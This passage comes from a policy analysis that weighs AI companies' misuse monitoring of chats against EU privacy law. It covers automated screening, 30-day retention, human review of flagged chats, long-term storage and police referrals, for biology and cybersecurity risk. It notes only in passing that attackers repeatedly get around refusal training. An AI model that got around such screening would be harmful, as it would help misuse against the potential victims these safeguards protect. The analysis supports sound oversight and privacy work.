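The companies' best argument is that a tiny chance of an enormous harm is still a large expected harm. Suppose that, without monitoring, there is a chance *p* each year that someone uses a company's model to start a pandemic. If monitoring would stop a share *s* of such attempts, and a pandemic would kill *H* people, the average number of deaths it prevents each year is

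*p* × *s* × *H*

Suppose a pandemic would kill ten million people and monitoring stops half of all attempts to start one. If *p* is one in 10,000, monitoring prevents 500 deaths a year on average, which would justify a good deal of scanning. If *p* is one in ten million, it prevents an average of one death every two years. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

The formula also justifies too much, since a large enough *H* would support having staff read every chat in full. The proportionality test guards against this because a company must establish that a measure is necessary before weighing its benefits against the loss of privacy. The company can't use an intrusive measure if a milder one would work as well, however severe the harm.

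A regulator would therefore compare each measure with the next mildest one, which reduces the benefit credited to it. If screening alone stops 50% of attempts and storing everyone's chats raises this to 55%, storage prevents 50 deaths a year at the higher probability and one every 20 years at the lower. The company can weigh only that gain against the privacy lost through storage. Severity still matters, though, because a milder measure that misses slightly more attackers isn't equally effective, and the difference is hard to dismiss when one missed attacker could kill millions.

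The probability of an attack is still unknown, but a regulator could ask an AI company for evidence that the threat from a particular model is genuine and at least foreseeable. The EU's Court of Justice asked the same of governments that wanted to store everyone's communications data. OpenAI puts a model in the second of its three tiers for biological and chemical risk if the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Test results showing that a model can do this are much stronger evidence of a foreseeable attack than general warnings about pandemics.

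A tier doesn't prove that a model has crossed a threshold, though, because OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing one when it couldn't rule this out. That is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, and the code likewise endorses the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed with the available data. Precaution is a good reason to start monitoring before there has been a disaster, but a poor one for continuing for years without measuring whether the monitoring works.

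An argument based on pandemics can also justify monitoring only for pandemic risks, but once a company has built software to scan every chat, it can easily add new targets. De Mello Barreto, who thinks the most serious AI risks may justify even legally required monitoring, suggests that independent boards could check for this kind of expansion and that users could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data.

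Monitoring for cyber misuse can be justified without appealing to the risk of catastrophe. Most of the published hacking cases appear to fall well short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. But these cases are frequent and have identifiable victims, and the GDPR already recognises protecting networks as an interest.

### Automated screening with nothing stored

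Software that checks an exchange and then deletes it is the easiest practice to defend, because nobody reads the text. The test results are good enough to show that screening helps in both fields. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests would be even less intrusive, but attackers have repeatedly found ways around such training.

Opponents can point out that the software checks everyone, including people writing about their health or politics. They can also cite the European data protection regulators' 2022 opinion against orders to scan private messages for grooming. But a match under those orders could lead to a report to the authorities, which is much more serious than a blocked answer from a chatbot.

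Screening would probably pass the test in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, the main condition is that the company doesn't block far more than necessary. The code encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Anthropic's initial block on almost all biology questions in Fable 5 would fit that standard badly if it were permanent, although refusing to answer limits the service more than it limits anyone's privacy. In cybersecurity, many more people do daily work that resembles an attack, so they need a way to contest a block or qualify for fewer restrictions.

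### Keeping everyone's chats for 30 days

Most consumer chats stay on the company's servers so that users can return to them. A 30-day rule matters most for text that would otherwise disappear, such as deleted chats, temporary chats and API traffic. For saved chats, the issue is whether the company may search the text for patterns of misuse.

The companies' strongest argument for storing chats is that the full extent of some attacks, such as the GTG-10007 hacking campaign, is visible only across many sessions. But nearly all the stored text comes from innocent people's conversations. The Court of Justice rejected a German law that required companies to keep location data, even though the required period was only four weeks, and chats usually reveal more than location data.

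The verdict here depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the GDPR, the company must show that its processing is necessary. The published cyber cases are enough to show that stored history can help, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a comparison showing that it needs 30 days rather than a shorter period. For biology, there is little public evidence even that stored history has helped catch someone planning an attack.

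The published evidence therefore doesn't meet the burden of proof for a 30-day period in either field. But the company has to prove its case to the regulator, not the public, so it could submit confidential figures if it has tested a shorter period. Under the code, companies already describe their safety measures and the limits of those measures to the EU's AI Office, though that office doesn't enforce the GDPR.

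A regulator would also ask why OpenAI can offer zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models if Anthropic needs to store text by default. Anthropic could reasonably answer that OpenAI's replacement system is only a few months old and that nobody outside OpenAI knows how much misuse it misses.

For biology, a milder alternative is to store only the exchanges that a topic filter identifies as biology. If these made up 2% of traffic, a company would store 98% less text. It would keep the microbiology student's questions about flu viruses but not her letter to her landlord. Someone developing a pathogen could hardly avoid the subject for long. The filter would work less well for cybersecurity, where it would miss more of an attack, because a hacker's request for a script that copies a database looks like routine programming.

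General storage is therefore easier to justify for cybersecurity than for biology. A regulator might accept it for cybersecurity for a limited time, perhaps a year, if the company tests shorter periods and reports the results. For biology alone, the regulator would probably insist on storage by topic. But once a company may store everything to catch hackers, the cybersecurity rule would in practice determine how much it keeps. A narrower rule for biology would then limit only what the company may search for biological misuse, and the same text would still be exposed to leaks and court orders.

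### Human reading of flagged chats

The law provides the best argument for human review. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions and the Court of Justice's ruling on metadata scanning both support having a person check the software's results. A company that banned people without reading their chats would protect their privacy but would treat many of them unfairly.

The case against it depends on how many innocent people's chats reviewers must read for each attacker. In the earlier example, software wrongly flagged about 12,000 users a week. If one user in 100,000 were attempting a serious cyberattack, reviewers would read the chats of roughly one innocent person for each attacker. If one in ten million were planning a biological attack, they would read the chats of about 120 innocent people for each attacker. These base rates are guesses, but serious biological misuse is almost certainly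 much rarer than serious cyberattacks, so reviewers would read more innocent people's chats for each case they found.

Reading the flagged exchange would probably pass the test in both fields, because nobody can correct the software's mistakes otherwise. Reading the rest of the user's history is harder to defend, and OpenAI publishes no limit on it. A regulator would probably want reviewers to start with the flagged exchange and record a reason for opening anything else.

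In biology, the company should also hide the user's name until a reviewer with relevant training thinks the case is serious. In cybersecurity, the evidence often lies in a pattern across several accounts. This justifies a wider search, but reviewers can usually limit the search to commands, code and technical records. Users in both fields need clear notice, because the Canadian findings suggest that a company can't assume people expect strangers to read what they type.

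### Do consumers need weaker protection than businesses?

A regulator would also ask why staff need to be able to open consumer chats at all. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers can now keep their prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic advertises this system as combining the privacy of zero data retention with "state-of-the-art safeguards for detecting misuse". After making that claim, the company will find it hard to argue that good detection requires staff access to consumer chats.

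Consumers have no security team, so an alert about a consumer's chat would go to the suspect. Someone other than the user therefore has to judge serious alerts, but that doesn't explain why the company's staff should be able to open chats that have produced no alert.

The other protections don't depend on a security team. A company could use the locked design suggested earlier, in which reviewers can open a flagged exchange only after a second automated check, and have an outside auditor inspect the access records. OpenAI's Private Retention shows that consumers wouldn't need their own cloud storage for this.

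Companies can reply more convincingly that nobody has shown that the business systems catch as many attackers. Neither company has published detection rates for its system, and a regulator can't call an alternative equally effective before anyone has measured it. Business customers also have to identify themselves and are often the victims of misuse, whereas a fraudster can open thousands of consumer accounts.

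That reply will weaken as the companies gather results. For now, a regulator would be more likely to give them a deadline to test a locked system for consumers than to declare the existing arrangement unlawful. If the locked system detected misuse about as well, wider staff access would fail on necessity. Large customers got the protection first because they have more bargaining power, but that isn't a legal reason to deny it to everyone else.

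### Long storage and reuse of flagged chats

Companies can defend long retention by arguing that banned attackers return, that a weapons project may last for years, and that old cases help them train better classifiers, which then flag fewer innocent people. They can also cite the code, which asks them to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. But that rule covers events such as a death or a major security breach, not a student's mistakenly flagged question, and it doesn't override other EU laws.

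Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged text is twice the maximum in the EU's temporary rules on scanning messages for child abuse, and OpenAI gives no limit at all. The verdict should depend on what the reviewer decided:

- If the reviewer confirmed serious misuse, storage for a fixed period would probably pass. A longer period is easier to justify in biology, where projects are slow and confirmed cases are rare. In cybersecurity, the company can often keep malware samples and network addresses and delete the conversation.
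- If the reviewer cleared the user, storage beyond a short period for checking the reviewer's work would probably fail.
- If nobody reviewed the flag, the company would struggle to explain why it needs the text for two years when it hasn't looked at it.

Anthropic's seven-year storage of classifier scores would raise the same difficulty for people it has cleared.

Training on flagged chats is a separate use that needs its own justification. In its December statement, the Data Protection Commission reminded people of their right to opt out of AI training, but Anthropic's policy lets the company train on flagged chats even from people who have opted out. Anthropic could argue that attackers would otherwise opt out and remove the most useful examples. That argument is decent for training a classifier but weaker for training a safety model that generates text.

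Because Anthropic's screening on Fable 5 also covers text from connected services, a flagged exchange could include an email from a user's friend who has never used Claude. Training even a classifier on that email would be hard to reconcile with the Irish regulator's view of private communications. A company would be safer if it removed such text, health details and other sensitive data before training, and used only cases whose labels a reviewer had confirmed.

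### Referral to the police

Reports to the police affect few users but can harm each of them more than anything else in the system. The best argument for reporting is the Tumbler Ridge case. According to AI Law Wiki, about 12 OpenAI employees urged the company to notify the police before the attack. The GDPR allows a company to use personal data when necessary to protect someone's life, and its recitals accept reports of possible crimes in individual cases.

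However, the Court of Justice has held that a private company can't, in principle, justify processing personal data by citing an interest in helping law enforcement that is unrelated to its business. Outsiders also can't tell how often mistaken reports happen, because OpenAI doesn't publish its totals.

An individual report about a credible threat to life would very probably pass the test if a person had reviewed the case first. Routinely forwarding flags would fail, because most of the people reported might be innocent. In biology cases, the company should consult a specialist before reporting anyone. A suspicious question isn't enough unless there are also signs of materials or a laboratory, or the user has said they want to hurt people.

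In cybersecurity cases, the company should first try warning the victim, which is less intrusive, unless lives are in danger or the law requires disclosure. Under the code, companies should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model to the AI Office within five days. That report describes the incident, the damage and the model's part in it, but the required details don't include the user's name.

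All the verdicts in the table are predictions. For each practice, the last column gives the most closely related ruling or official position, but none of these decided on the practice itself.

| Practice | Biology | Cybersecurity | Main conditions | Nearest ruling or official position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated screening, nothing stored | Probably passes | Probably passes | Narrow targets and a way to contest blocks | EU authorities' 2022 opinion against orders to scan private messages for grooming |
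| Everyone's chats kept for 30 days | Probably fails if storage by topic works as well | May pass for a limited time | Tests of shorter periods, with results for the regulator | EU court ruling against a law requiring four weeks' storage of location data |
| Human reading of flagged chats | Passes for the flagged exchange; wider reading needs a recorded reason | Passes for the exchange and related technical activity | Clear notice, limited access, and a test of locked storage for consumers | Canadian finding that users didn't expect human trainers to read chats |
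| Long storage and reuse | Passes for confirmed cases, probably fails for cleared users | Same, with less need to keep the conversation | Fixed deletion dates; private messages removed before training | Irish position that training on private communications breaks the GDPR |
| Referral to police | Passes for a credible threat to life, after specialist advice | Passes if lives are in danger; otherwise warn the victim first | Individual review and published totals | EU court ruling that companies can't in principle rely on an interest in law enforcement |
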